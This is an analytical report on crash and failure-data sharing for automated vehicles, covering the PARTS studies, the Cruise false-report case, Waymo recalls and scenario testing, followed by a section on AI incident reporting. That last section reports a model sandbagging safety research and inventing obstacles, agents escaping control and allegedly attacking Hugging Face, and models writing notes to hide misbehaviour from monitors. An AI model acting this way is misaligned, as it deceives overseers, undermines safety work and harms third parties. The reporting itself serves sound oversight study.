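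Among 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, cars with automatic braking were overrepresented on curved roads, on wintry surfaces and among older drivers. The result for curved roads is consistent with Aukema and colleagues' earlier finding of a 34% reduction on curved roads and a 50% reduction on straight ones. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19, and cars with lane assistance were overrepresented in crashes on roads with three lanes or five or more.

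PARTS treats these associations as leads to investigate rather than as proven faults. For example, teenagers might step out more suddenly than adults, or they might cross where the sensors have a poor view. An engineer could separate the two explanations on a test track by independently varying how fast a dummy moves and where it is hidden.

### Fitted, but not necessarily switched on

All of these studies record whether the factory fitted a feature, but not whether the driver had it switched on or whether it did anything before the crash. The 49% is therefore the benefit of owning a car with automatic braking, which a buyer or regulator may want to know, rather than the share of crashes that automatic braking prevents when it is working.

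For automatic braking, the crash reduction measured across cars with the feature is probably close to the reduction when it is on, because most drivers leave it on. But Aukema and colleagues cite evidence that drivers may switch lane keeping off half the time. If so, and if the crashes it could prevent are spread evenly between the times when it is on and off, a measured reduction of 5% would mean about 10% when the feature is on. Careful drivers may be more likely to leave it on, though, which would make this correction wrong.

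The police reports also leave out many minor crashes and seldom describe lane markings or visibility. Half of the matched crashes happened in Florida or Texas, so the results are better evidence about braking on warm, wet roads than on ice. The studies average over automatic braking systems of very different quality, from a basic 2015 system to the best one of 2023.

PARTS hopes to use data sent by the cars to measure how many miles people drive with each feature available and active. Its mileage study suggests that manufacturers could supply better exposure figures without giving up much privacy. Estimates made by drawing a line between odometer readings were generally within 500 miles, even when a reading was two years from the date of interest. Yearly or quarterly totals would be enough for many purposes and reveal far less about a driver than a record of every trip.

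### Why the results stop at driver assistance

MITRE describes the work on driver assistance as a foundation for studying higher levels of automation. But eight years after PARTS began, its published results still concern features that help a human driver. The data in the mileage study do not include automated driving systems.

Membership is part of the explanation, since NHTSA says only vehicle manufacturers can currently join. Waymo, which fits its system to other companies' cars, is not listed as a member. Tesla is listed, but it was not among the nine manufacturers in the effectiveness studies.

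The method is also poorly suited to automated driving. PARTS needs large numbers of similar cars with and without a feature, used by similar people on similar roads. No group of otherwise identical cars with human drivers does the same work as robotaxis on the same streets. Robotaxi fleets are also small. The mileage study covered about 90 billion miles, more than 300 times Waymo's driverless total.

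Even the substitute for mileage would be unreliable, because it works only if the feature has almost no effect on how often a car is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind about 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. If that difference is real, a system that prevented 70% of its own crashes into the vehicle ahead would appear to prevent only 50%.

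A pool for automated driving would therefore need actual mileage, broken down by place and time of day, and a common rule for which crashes to count. Operators already have the mileage figures, and a third party could combine them without showing one company's numbers to another. This would give a more accurate crash rate. To find out why the cars crash, engineers would also need sensor recordings and software logs, which reveal much more about how a company's system works than a list of the features fitted to its cars.

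## Why developers keep failure data to themselves

Self-driving car companies have published many recordings of ordinary driving but very few of crashes and near misses. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with such recordings (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025).

### What twelve insiders said

The researchers, most of them at Cornell University, recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks because companies wanted to protect their intellectual property, which made open recruitment difficult. The twelve interviewees each came from a different organisation. Six worked in the traditional car industry and six for specialists in automated driving, and three also had university affiliations. Most were engineers or researchers, with between five and more than 15 years of experience.

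Each interview took place by video in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. The researchers asked how the interviewees collect and manage data on dangerous events, what they think about sharing it with outsiders, and how they would prefer to work. Two of the researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing data, and one complained that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "collect the same data over and over". But no interviewee reported using other organisations' crash or near-miss data to design their own cars.

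The first main finding is that a crash dataset gives away much more than the crash. Interviewees described four kinds of knowledge that a rival could extract from it:

- **What the company counts as dangerous.** One team looked for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision. A rival who saw that label could copy the idea.
- **How its software learns.** The way a company selects, stores and labels recordings offers clues to the design of its machine-learning models. The recordings can also reveal sensors and prototypes that it has not yet released.
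- **Where its cars fail.** One interviewee went through every image that a model had got wrong, worked out why, added similar images to the training set and tested again. A collection of such images is a list of weaknesses and a guide to repairing them.
- **Who might be liable.** Many rare events involve drivers breaking the law, for example by using a phone. If a company shares those recordings, its customers may refuse to let it collect more.

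Such datasets are also expensive. Cars record far more than anyone can watch, and one interviewee said there was no easy way to search for the 20 situations in which a vehicle had struggled most. Another interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data. Teams that have paid for this work guard the data, and Sandhaus and colleagues found that sharing it is politically fraught even within a company.

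The second finding is that staff see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. They agreed that safe roads are a public good, but thought that the work of finding and labelling dangerous events made the results company property. One said, "The data is the new gold." Many believed their own company led the industry in some part of this work, such as labelling, anonymisation or finding rare events. They named different skills, so they could all be right. If they are, each company has something to learn from the others.

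The paper calls both barriers "previously unknown", which is too strong. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Roundtable on Data for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a December 2017 meeting of more than 60 people, from organisations including Waymo, Tesla and General Motors. Participants already warned that sensor data is tied to proprietary algorithms and that companies have little incentive to exchange it. The interviews add detail about what the data would reveal.

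The study's twelve interviewees can't represent an industry, and those who agreed to talk were probably more open than their colleagues. The study covers Western companies and relies on what the interviewees said about their work, without observing it. Few, if any, of them had jobs that involved approving data releases, as a lawyer's or senior executive's would. The study is therefore better evidence about commercial and technical worries than about legal ones.

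One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, in which companies take turns training a shared model on their private data and exchange the improved model instead of the recordings. Interviewees said that similar methods had improved medical algorithms by 30 to 40%, but gave no result for driving. Even if the method works as well for cars, other companies would not learn which failures the model was trained on, which they would need to know to design tests.

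### Legal, public and technical obstacles

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, EFF, an American digital-rights group, urged self-driving car companies to share the sensor recordings of such crashes with competitors, regulators and researchers. Commercial secrecy is one of the reasons companies don't share these recordings.

Developers also keep failure data to themselves because they fear lawsuits. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. An engineer's note that the car often fails to detect cyclists would help an injured cyclist prove that the company knew. Participants at the government's roundtable raised liability as a concern and suggested legal protections and licensing agreements. However, keeping data from competitors gives a company only limited protection, because the cyclist's lawyers can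 demand its internal records anyway.

Sharing adds two legal risks. Lawyers in other cases may find the record, and companies that receive it can no longer claim ignorance of the danger. Templeton (2018) similarly argues, in *What if teams were forced to contribute robocar incident data?*, that a company would pay heavily in court if it declined to use a shared library of tests and then had a crash that the library would have prevented. The best solution is probably a law that keeps the pooled copy out of court but leaves the original records available to victims. Companies would then face little extra risk from sharing.

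Companies may also hesitate to send data to a regulator that can use it to order a recall or suspend a permit. In aviation, having pilots report to NASA instead reduced this fear. The same approach could work for near misses, but no regulator can promise to ignore a car that is dangerous now. It can still promise not to penalize companies for the act of reporting, and it can penalize those that fail to report. Under NHTSA's *General Motors Consent Order* (2014), General Motors agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum for a related series of violations, for failing to tell the agency about a safety defect within five working days.

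A company that discloses its failures can look worse than one that hides them, just as Tesla's better crash detection raises its count of driver-assistance crashes compared with Ford's. EFF cites criticism of Tesla for shifting blame after a 2016 death involving its Autopilot system. Such defensiveness makes it harder for others to learn from a crash. Publicity would be fairer if every company had to report under the same rules and publish its mileage. A confidential pool of failure data would avoid publicity altogether.

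There is more disagreement about privacy. Most of the interviewees said they already blur faces in their recordings, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be an excuse for not sharing. EFF supports sharing but doubted in 2018 that anyone could reliably anonymise large amounts of vehicle sensor data. Both views are reasonable because they concern different amounts of data. Blurring may be enough for the few seconds before a crash if the recipients also sign a contract not to identify anyone, but it would not be enough for publishing months of a fleet's recordings. People can identify a victim from even a short clip if the crash was in the news, and blurring may hide where a pedestrian was looking.

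Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle. It forbids rivals to fix prices or agree to hold back improvements, so lawyers are wary of meetings between rivals' engineers. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pool of past crash records is very different from such an agreement, especially if a third party keeps each company's records from the others and excludes prices and product plans. The roundtable's list of general challenges does not mention competition law.

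Finally, companies that want to share may find one another's recordings hard to use. Templeton points out that cars carry different sensors in different places, so a raw log is most useful to the company that made it. Some sensors are secret, and companies lack a common definition of a near miss. EFF replies that software can often learn from recordings made with other sensors, and companies can share a description of the scenario instead of the raw data. Incompatible formats make sharing more expensive, but they don't fully explain why companies refuse, because companies still rarely share such data even though researchers have built tools for exchanging it.

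### A game between two companies

Even if sharing would benefit every company, each may prefer to withhold its own data. The following invented figures illustrate why. Suppose that companies A and B would each gain $5 million a year from the other's crash data, through safer cars and faster development. Sharing its own data costs a company $2 million, half for preparing the data and half for lost competitive advantage. The table gives each company's net gain in millions of dollars.

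| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 5 |
| A withholds | A: 5, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If company B shares its failure data, company A gains $5 million by withholding its own and $3 million by sharing. If B withholds, A gains nothing by withholding and loses $2 million by sharing. Withholding is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained $3 million if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever sharing costs a company something, but less than the other company gains.

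Changing the rules changes A's choice:

| Arrangement | B shares: A shares | B shares: A withholds | B withholds: A shares | B withholds: A withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Mandate with an expected penalty of 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Pool open only to contributors | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Public subsidy of 2.5 for sharing | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Recipient pays supplier 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

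A mandate to share failure data works if the expected penalty for withholding it (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeds the $2 million cost of sharing. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the fine must be more than $20 million.

In a reciprocal pool, a third party releases data only to companies that have contributed their own. If B withholds, A has wasted $1 million on preparing its data, but B has not seen it. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the chance that B shares, A should share when:

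3p − 1 × (1 − p) > 0, which gives p > 25%

It therefore helps if companies commit to joining before any of them prepares its data. The third party also has to check what they contribute, because a company could submit only its least informative incidents.

Reciprocity is least attractive to the company with the most data. If B's records are worth only $1 million to A but getting them would cost A $2 million, A would do better to stay out. This problem is realistic, since Templeton judged in 2018 that Waymo had more experience than all its competitors combined.

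A subsidy can persuade such a company to share, and the companies that receive the data can fund it instead of taxpayers. In the last row of the table, the recipient pays the supplier $2.5 million. The payments cancel out when both companies share, but a company no longer does better by withholding its data. Templeton proposed a market of this kind, with the highest prices for new and dangerous situations. Somebody would have to judge the quality of the entries, since another recording of a familiar kind of jaywalker adds little.

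### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a legal duty to report its crashes, but it left out the most damaging fact about one of them, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

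NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) record what Cruise told each authority:

| Authority | What Cruise provided on 3 October | When it provided the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A copy of the full video, but a written report that omitted the dragging | A corrected report on 3 November, after a second incomplete one on 11 October |
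| California DMV | A video showing that, according to the DMV, ended when the car first stopped | Full video on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call describing an immediate stop | Full video on 19 October |

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. The same day, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with all three authorities, a claim the commission called misleading.

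After a three-month investigation, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had not intentionally deceived regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Staff had tried to play the full video of the accident in meetings, but a poor internet connection kept freezing it. They then "remained silent" about what the officials could not see, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Luu's *Cruise report* (2024), a set of notes on the firm's findings, quotes the firm as saying that Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident. Fear of bad publicity therefore explains the omission better than a wish to protect trade secrets does.

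The law firm's finding about intent concerned the briefings. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that it provided a false written report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors announced the agreement in November 2024 in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
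|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000, with the charge held over Cruise for three years |

Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000. Claims Journal (2024) described the final $112,500 as the maximum penalty allowed, although the commission's 2023 ruling also cited a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counted separately. The extra reporting that NHTSA required from Cruise covers much of what the agency's general crash order leaves out. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage by postal code, its important software updates, its cars' known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added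 missing details to four.

The three fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA*. Its co-founders and nine other leaders left, and it laid off 24% of its staff, according to CBT News' *Independent investigation uncovers systemic issues in GM's Cruise division*. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

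Losing the permit cost Cruise far more than the fines did, but misrepresenting safety information was only one of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension. The other was that the cars were unsafe, which would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging at once. The case therefore does not prove that honesty would have saved the permit. A manager who expects a suspension either way has little to lose by concealing a failure.

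Authorities can change that calculation by visibly treating candid companies better. The prosecutors took account of Cruise's later cooperation, which included publishing its internal investigation and sharing some privileged documents. Authorities can also make concealment harder by comparing what a company has told each of them. The DMV learned of the dragging in a conversation with another authority.

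### Arguments against compulsory sharing

Cruise withheld information from regulators. A wider mandate would make companies share their failures with competitors too. According to Templeton, NHTSA proposed in 2016 that companies share data on serious incidents, but dropped the idea after they objected. He thinks the moral case for requiring this is easy to make, since the companies learn on public roads. But he worries that a five-person start-up would get for free what another company had spent years and a fortune collecting, and that companies might then spend less on finding failures.

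Suppose it costs $3 million to find a new kind of failure. Knowing about it is worth $5 million to a company while its rivals don't know, but only $2 million once they do. The company will look for the failure only if it can keep the result to itself. This is a serious objection to sharing what companies learn from expensive tests. The objection is much weaker for crashes in ordinary service, which companies don't pay to discover. Fixing a dangerous fault also prevents injuries and lawsuits, whoever else knows about it. Templeton gives no estimate of how much testing a sharing mandate would discourage.

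A duty to share may also discourage companies from recording failures, because they would only have to share data they had collected. Interviewees told Sandhaus and colleagues that having more data made their companies more responsible for improving safety, which gives companies a reason to collect less even without a duty to share. Compulsory recorders, like those the NTSB wants for driver assistance, would help with crashes but less with near misses, which have no agreed definition.

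Companies could also move their tests to private tracks or to countries without a mandate. This is less of a risk with robotaxi services than with test programmes, because a company that wants paying passengers in San Francisco has to drive there, and the state can make sharing data a condition of the permit. Ensuring that the data is useful is harder. Cruise filed its first two reports to NHTSA on time, but neither mentioned that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

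The case for requiring companies to share failure data is strongest for crashes that injure people. Police and hospitals usually have their own records of these crashes, so a company gains little by not recording them. For near misses and failures found in tests, it looks more promising to pay companies for their data or to set up a pool where they share it in return for access to others' data, because a company that benefits from sharing failures has a reason to keep looking for more.

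## Turning one company's incident into a test for all

A company can describe a failure without sharing its recordings. If its car hits a child, it can share where the child and the car were at each moment, and other companies can test their software in the same situation. These positions reveal much less than the sensor data, which the Cornell interviewees feared would show rivals how their own software learns.

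In the United States, the usual response to a dangerous fault is a recall, which repairs one company's vehicles but doesn't oblige any other company to check its own. Between June 2025 and July 2026, follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

### From an event to a scenario

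On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). She had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Turning an event like this into a test for other cars would take six steps, each of which loses some information.

1. Engineers reconstruct the event, ideally from the car's sensor log. A police report is a poorer starting point because its speeds and timings are often estimates. Even a perfect log can't show what the girl would have done if the car had braked earlier.
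2. They remove private and proprietary details, such as faces, the exact place, the raw sensor data and the software's internal calculations. Any glare or reflection that hid the girl from a camera may disappear with the images, and so does the best evidence of why the software reacted as it did.
3. They write the scenario in a standard format. ASAM, a standards body that grew out of the German car industry, publishes OpenDRIVE for road layouts and OpenSCENARIO for movements. The girl becomes a figure with a path and a speed. Small cues, such as feet visible under the SUV, are lost unless someone adds them.
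4. They choose which values to vary, such as her running speed and the car's distance when she appears. One event shows that a combination is possible but not how often it occurs, so the results can't give a crash rate.
5. Other companies run the scenario on their own systems. If it starts two seconds before the impact with the car at its original speed, a rival's car gets no credit for the caution that might have made it slow down near the school. The scenario therefore has to start early enough for each car to choose its own speed.
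6. Someone compares the results. A count of passes hides how close each car came to hitting the girl, and if every company uses its own simulator, some of the differences will come from the simulators.

### Waymo's cars in construction zones

One Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove into freeway construction by passing between the cones that closed off the lane next to them. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

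Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

The filing mentions no collisions, and without a collision, NHTSA's crash order would not have required Waymo to report these 13 events. The recall put them on the public record. There were other accounts too. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a Bay Area couple's account of a Waymo that sped through a construction zone followed by police.

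The filing gives no speeds, lane layout or lighting, so the illustrative scenario below uses invented values. A car is in the open lane. Cones close the lane to its right, where a crew is working.

| Quantity | Settings |
|---|---|
| Speed at the start | 45, 55 or 65 miles per hour |
| Gap between cones | 12, 24 or 40 metres |
| Hazard in the open lane | None, a slow truck, or a stationary object 150 metres ahead |
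| Light | Daylight, or night with work lamps |
| Advance warning sign | Present or missing |
| Kept fixed | Straight, dry road; position of the crew |

These settings make 108 combinations. The runs without a hazard help separate the two causes that Waymo named. A car that enters the closed lane when its own lane is clear has probably failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that does so only when there is an obstacle has more likely treated the obstacle as the greater danger.

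Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. At 65 miles per hour, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 85 metres. If the object is 150 metres ahead, the car has no good reason to leave its lane. At 60 metres, the car could not stop in time, and driving between the cones into the closed lane might be the safest choice if nobody was working there. A rule that failed every car for entering the closed lane would then favour a car that hit the object.

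The scenario also leaves out part of Waymo's remedy. Waymo changed how it identifies planned construction zones in advance and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that has entered one. To test those measures, the tester would have to notify each company of the closure before some runs but not others.

### Cars that obstruct emergency crews

In a letter of 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA said such scenes are not rare exceptions.

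The letter addresses the whole industry, which suggests that several companies have the problem, but it names none and gives no counts. Every specific incident in the Claims Journal report involved a Waymo, including one in Dallas where the car partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. Waymo is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, so its cars would appear most often even if every company's cars were equally prone to the fault. The public evidence therefore shows that the failure has happened repeatedly, but not yet that several companies share it.

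Researchers could find out with a shared test. For example, a fire engine might approach an autonomous car from behind on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, while the tester varies the siren, lights, smoke and a firefighter's hand signals. The natural measure is how many seconds the car delays the fire engine, compared with a run without the car.

Lawmakers are already acting without such a test. A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin would give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for encounters with emergency crews, according to Mondaq (2026). It would also let authorities order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, with two minutes to comply. California has already passed a law on the subject. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the law expands reporting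 and requires, among other things, local technicians who can attend incidents, but most of it takes effect only in July 2028.

### NHTSA's planned competency tests

In March 2026, NHTSA began work on national performance requirements for automated driving. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things a car must be able to do, and a repeatable test for each. According to the Office of Management and Budget's listing, the plan also includes measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency.

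Before the rule, incidents could show which competencies matter and supply realistic values for the tests. "Responds correctly to a closed lane" is too vague to test, but the Phoenix and Bay Area events suggest at least two specific versions, one with a closed ramp and one with a gap between cones. After the rule, incident reports could show whether cars that do well in the test also cause fewer problems on the road. The carmakers' partnership PARTS made that kind of comparison for automatic braking. To do the same for emergency scenes, NHTSA would first need to collect the incidents consistently, which its crash order does not do.

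Progress has been slow. The first formal step, an advance notice asking for public comment, was due in October 2026, but Legal 500 still described it as forthcoming on 5 November. NHTSA also scheduled a workshop on research and regulation for 1–2 December, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

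To gather data for the standards, NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, which it announced on 30 July in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. If the consortium takes the full three years, it will finish at least six months after the officials' deadline, so the first requirements would have to rely on its early results. NHTSA is also updating its guidance for developers for the first time since 2017, and the update will cover encounters with emergency crews. Guidance could arrive sooner than a standard, but companies would not have to follow it.

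### Existing collections of scenarios

Researchers have been collecting examples of dangerous situations for years, mostly from public sources. Sandhaus and colleagues list the main sources: government crash reports, police and news reports, dashcam videos, crowd-sourced accounts, and simulations with unexpected objects placed on the road. Some researchers roughly reconstruct crashes from police reports, and others add information about the location to reports that lack detail. Sandhaus and colleagues found no public dataset of real recordings of dangerous events from automated test vehicles.

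The best crash reconstructions concern human drivers. Since 1999, investigators from the German In-Depth Accident Study have attended about 2,000 injury crashes a year around Hanover and Dresden and measured the scenes. The German government and the car industry share the cost. For many of the crashes, the project supplies a digital record of how the vehicles moved in the last seconds before impact, which manufacturers use to estimate what a new braking system would have prevented. This shows that competitors will pay for a shared collection of crashes when the failures in it are mostly drivers' mistakes rather than their own.

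Some collections contain scenarios instead of crashes. The University of Warwick in England helps run one, Safety Pool, which is open to outside organisations. American researchers have concentrated more on lists of what to test. In a report for NHTSA, Rao, Deosthale and colleagues reviewed existing catalogues of pre-crash situations and the competencies others had proposed for automated cars. An industry guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies*, recommends linking each competency to key scenarios in a car's operating domain.

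It is easier to find out what these collections contain than whether they have improved any cars. In one documented use, Wang, Rahimi and colleagues tested the open-source program Autoware.ai on a set of scenarios called the Mcity driver licensing test and judged the results promising (*Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle*, 2024). In the later Michigan simulations, described above, a newer version of Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles. The results don't contradict each other, because the versions and methods differ, but a program can handle a list of set situations well and still crash far more often than people do in continuous traffic.

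### "Exam questions" from competitors

The Cornell team that interviewed company insiders proposes that companies turn what they learn into "exam questions" for everyone's cars. One question might combine pedestrians approaching from one side with vehicles from the other (Kelley, 2025, *Why companies don't share AV crash data*). A federal agency could build a virtual city with busy junctions and crowded streets that every company's software would have to get through. Universities could act as go-betweens so that companies would not have to publish their data.

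This addresses the interviewees' main worry fairly well, because a question contains no video or labels. Rivals still learn what a company considers dangerous, but only from the situations it chooses to submit.

The proposal is weaker on which cases companies would choose to submit. Qian Yang, one of the researchers, suggests that a company would want its cases in the exam "because my car probably has passed those tests". That motive is plausible, and it would produce useful questions whenever a company submitted a failure it had just fixed. Waymo could have submitted the gap between the cones at the end of June, when its own cars had new software and its rivals' might never have faced the situation. But no company would submit a failure it had not yet fixed, so if every company's cars had trouble with thick smoke, the exam would not cover it.

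Companies could also submit easy questions, or ones that suit their own sensors. The organiser could reduce this by accepting only questions that come with evidence that a real system, perhaps an older version of the company's own, has failed them. The team has not tried the idea with competing companies, so it is unclear how many would take part unless they were legally required or paid to.

### An independent body that keeps renewing the tests

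Under the National Academies committee's proposal, operators would have to report incidents to an independent, publicly funded body for their field. That body would analyse the causes and publish regular assessments, much as governments publish crash-test results, and experts would keep revising the tests. The committee also wants a way to force operators to upgrade systems already in use, so that discovered faults are fixed.

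The proposal's criterion for reporting needs changing. Operators would have to report incidents "caused by misinterpretation of the actual environment", so they would need to settle the cause before they knew whether to report. The criterion could also miss incidents like the one in the Bay Area, where Waymo's cars may have recognised the cones but given them too little weight, which is arguably a bad decision rather than a misinterpretation. Requiring operators to report visible events, such as entering a closed lane or delaying an ambulance, would avoid both problems.

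The committee gives no costs, but they can be roughly estimated. NHTSA's crash order costs companies about $2.4 million a year in staff time. If adding near misses multiplied the number of reports by ten, the cost would be about $24 million a year, shared among some 100 companies. Writing the scenarios would cost much less. If the body turned 100 incidents a year into scenarios and each took an engineer three weeks, it would need about six engineers.

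Running the scenarios would be the hard part. Testing ten companies on 100 scenarios, each with 108 combinations, would take 108,000 runs. At ten minutes each, one track would need two years of continuous work to finish one year's tests. Most of the runs would have to take place in simulation, so either companies would have to give the body a working copy of their software or the body would have to trust the companies' simulators. Spot checks on a track, like those Waymo uses for its own simulator, would give the body more reason to trust them.

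Changing tests are also hard to reconcile with American vehicle law. A federal safety standard must state its requirements objectively, and its tests must let manufacturers make sure that a vehicle complies. NHTSA's head told Stillman that manufacturers should be able to know this "with certainty", which they can't do if they haven't seen the test questions. The National Academies also acknowledge that neither regulations nor voluntary standards change quickly. The most workable arrangement is probably a fixed legal minimum plus a public rating based on changing tests. The committee seems to have something similar in mind, since it wants its tests to examine safety beyond the minimum standards.

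A test set built from past failures will still miss new ones. Waymo's record over nine months shows how varied they can be:

- In September 2025, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.
- In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes.
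- In June 2026, it issued the construction-zone recall.

A perfect test for school buses would not have shown how a car handles floods. Even within the third recall, a test based on the April events would have included a closed ramp and a sign. A car could have passed that test and still driven between the cones in May.

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much a collection is missing, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. Sort the incidents into kinds, and count those whose kind has appeared only once:

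chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ incidents of a kind seen only once / all incidents

If a library contains 200 incidents and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 20%. That is close to the figure for Waymo, whose own scenarios left out a quarter of the dangerous cases from road testing. The estimate depends on how finely people divide incidents into kinds. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, so it would understate the chance of a new kind of incident when a company starts driving on freeways or in snow.

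Old tests are still worth keeping. The school-bus recall covered only software released on or after 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. A permanent school-bus test might have caught it before that release. To find new failures, the experts would need to add other sources, such as automated searches and situations that no company has yet reported. Each year, the independent body could then publish the share of new incidents that no existing test had covered. If that share did not fall over several years in the same operating domains, the experts would know that their tests were not keeping up with new failures.

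## Incident reporting by developers of general-purpose AI

A car crash happens at a definite place and time and usually leaves damage that others can see. Harm from general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) can lack all of these features. The difference is greatest when a model works as a software agent, carrying out a task by itself on websites, in computer code or through online accounts.

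### Harm without a crash site

Some failures never appear as a single event. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on the company's flagship model. When researchers gave the model safety research to do, they noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. Any one session might have gone badly by chance, so none of them is clearly an incident. The researchers needed an experiment to measure the harm because it is a difference between two averages.

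Exposure has no agreed unit either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a review in which OpenAI searched "billions" of agent runs for misbehaviour. OpenAI has also admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A rate calculated from these figures, such as one loss of control in 25 million runs (80 divided by two billion), would mean very little, because the figures may cover different runs and a run may last seconds or days. Incidents are just as hard to count. California alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents took part in an attack of about two and a half days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That could count as one incident or several hundred.

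OpenAI has published rates for one narrow behaviour, in which a model summarises its work for its own later use and includes an instruction to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. Its monitors found this in 2.15% of the summaries they checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour, Fortune (2026) reported in September. If Astra's summaries have become less revealing too, some of the eightfold drop is due to worse detection.

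A fault in a general-purpose model can affect every product that other companies build on it, and the developer may be the last to learn of the problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll of consumers who had reported problems with products. Of these, 81% had told a retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

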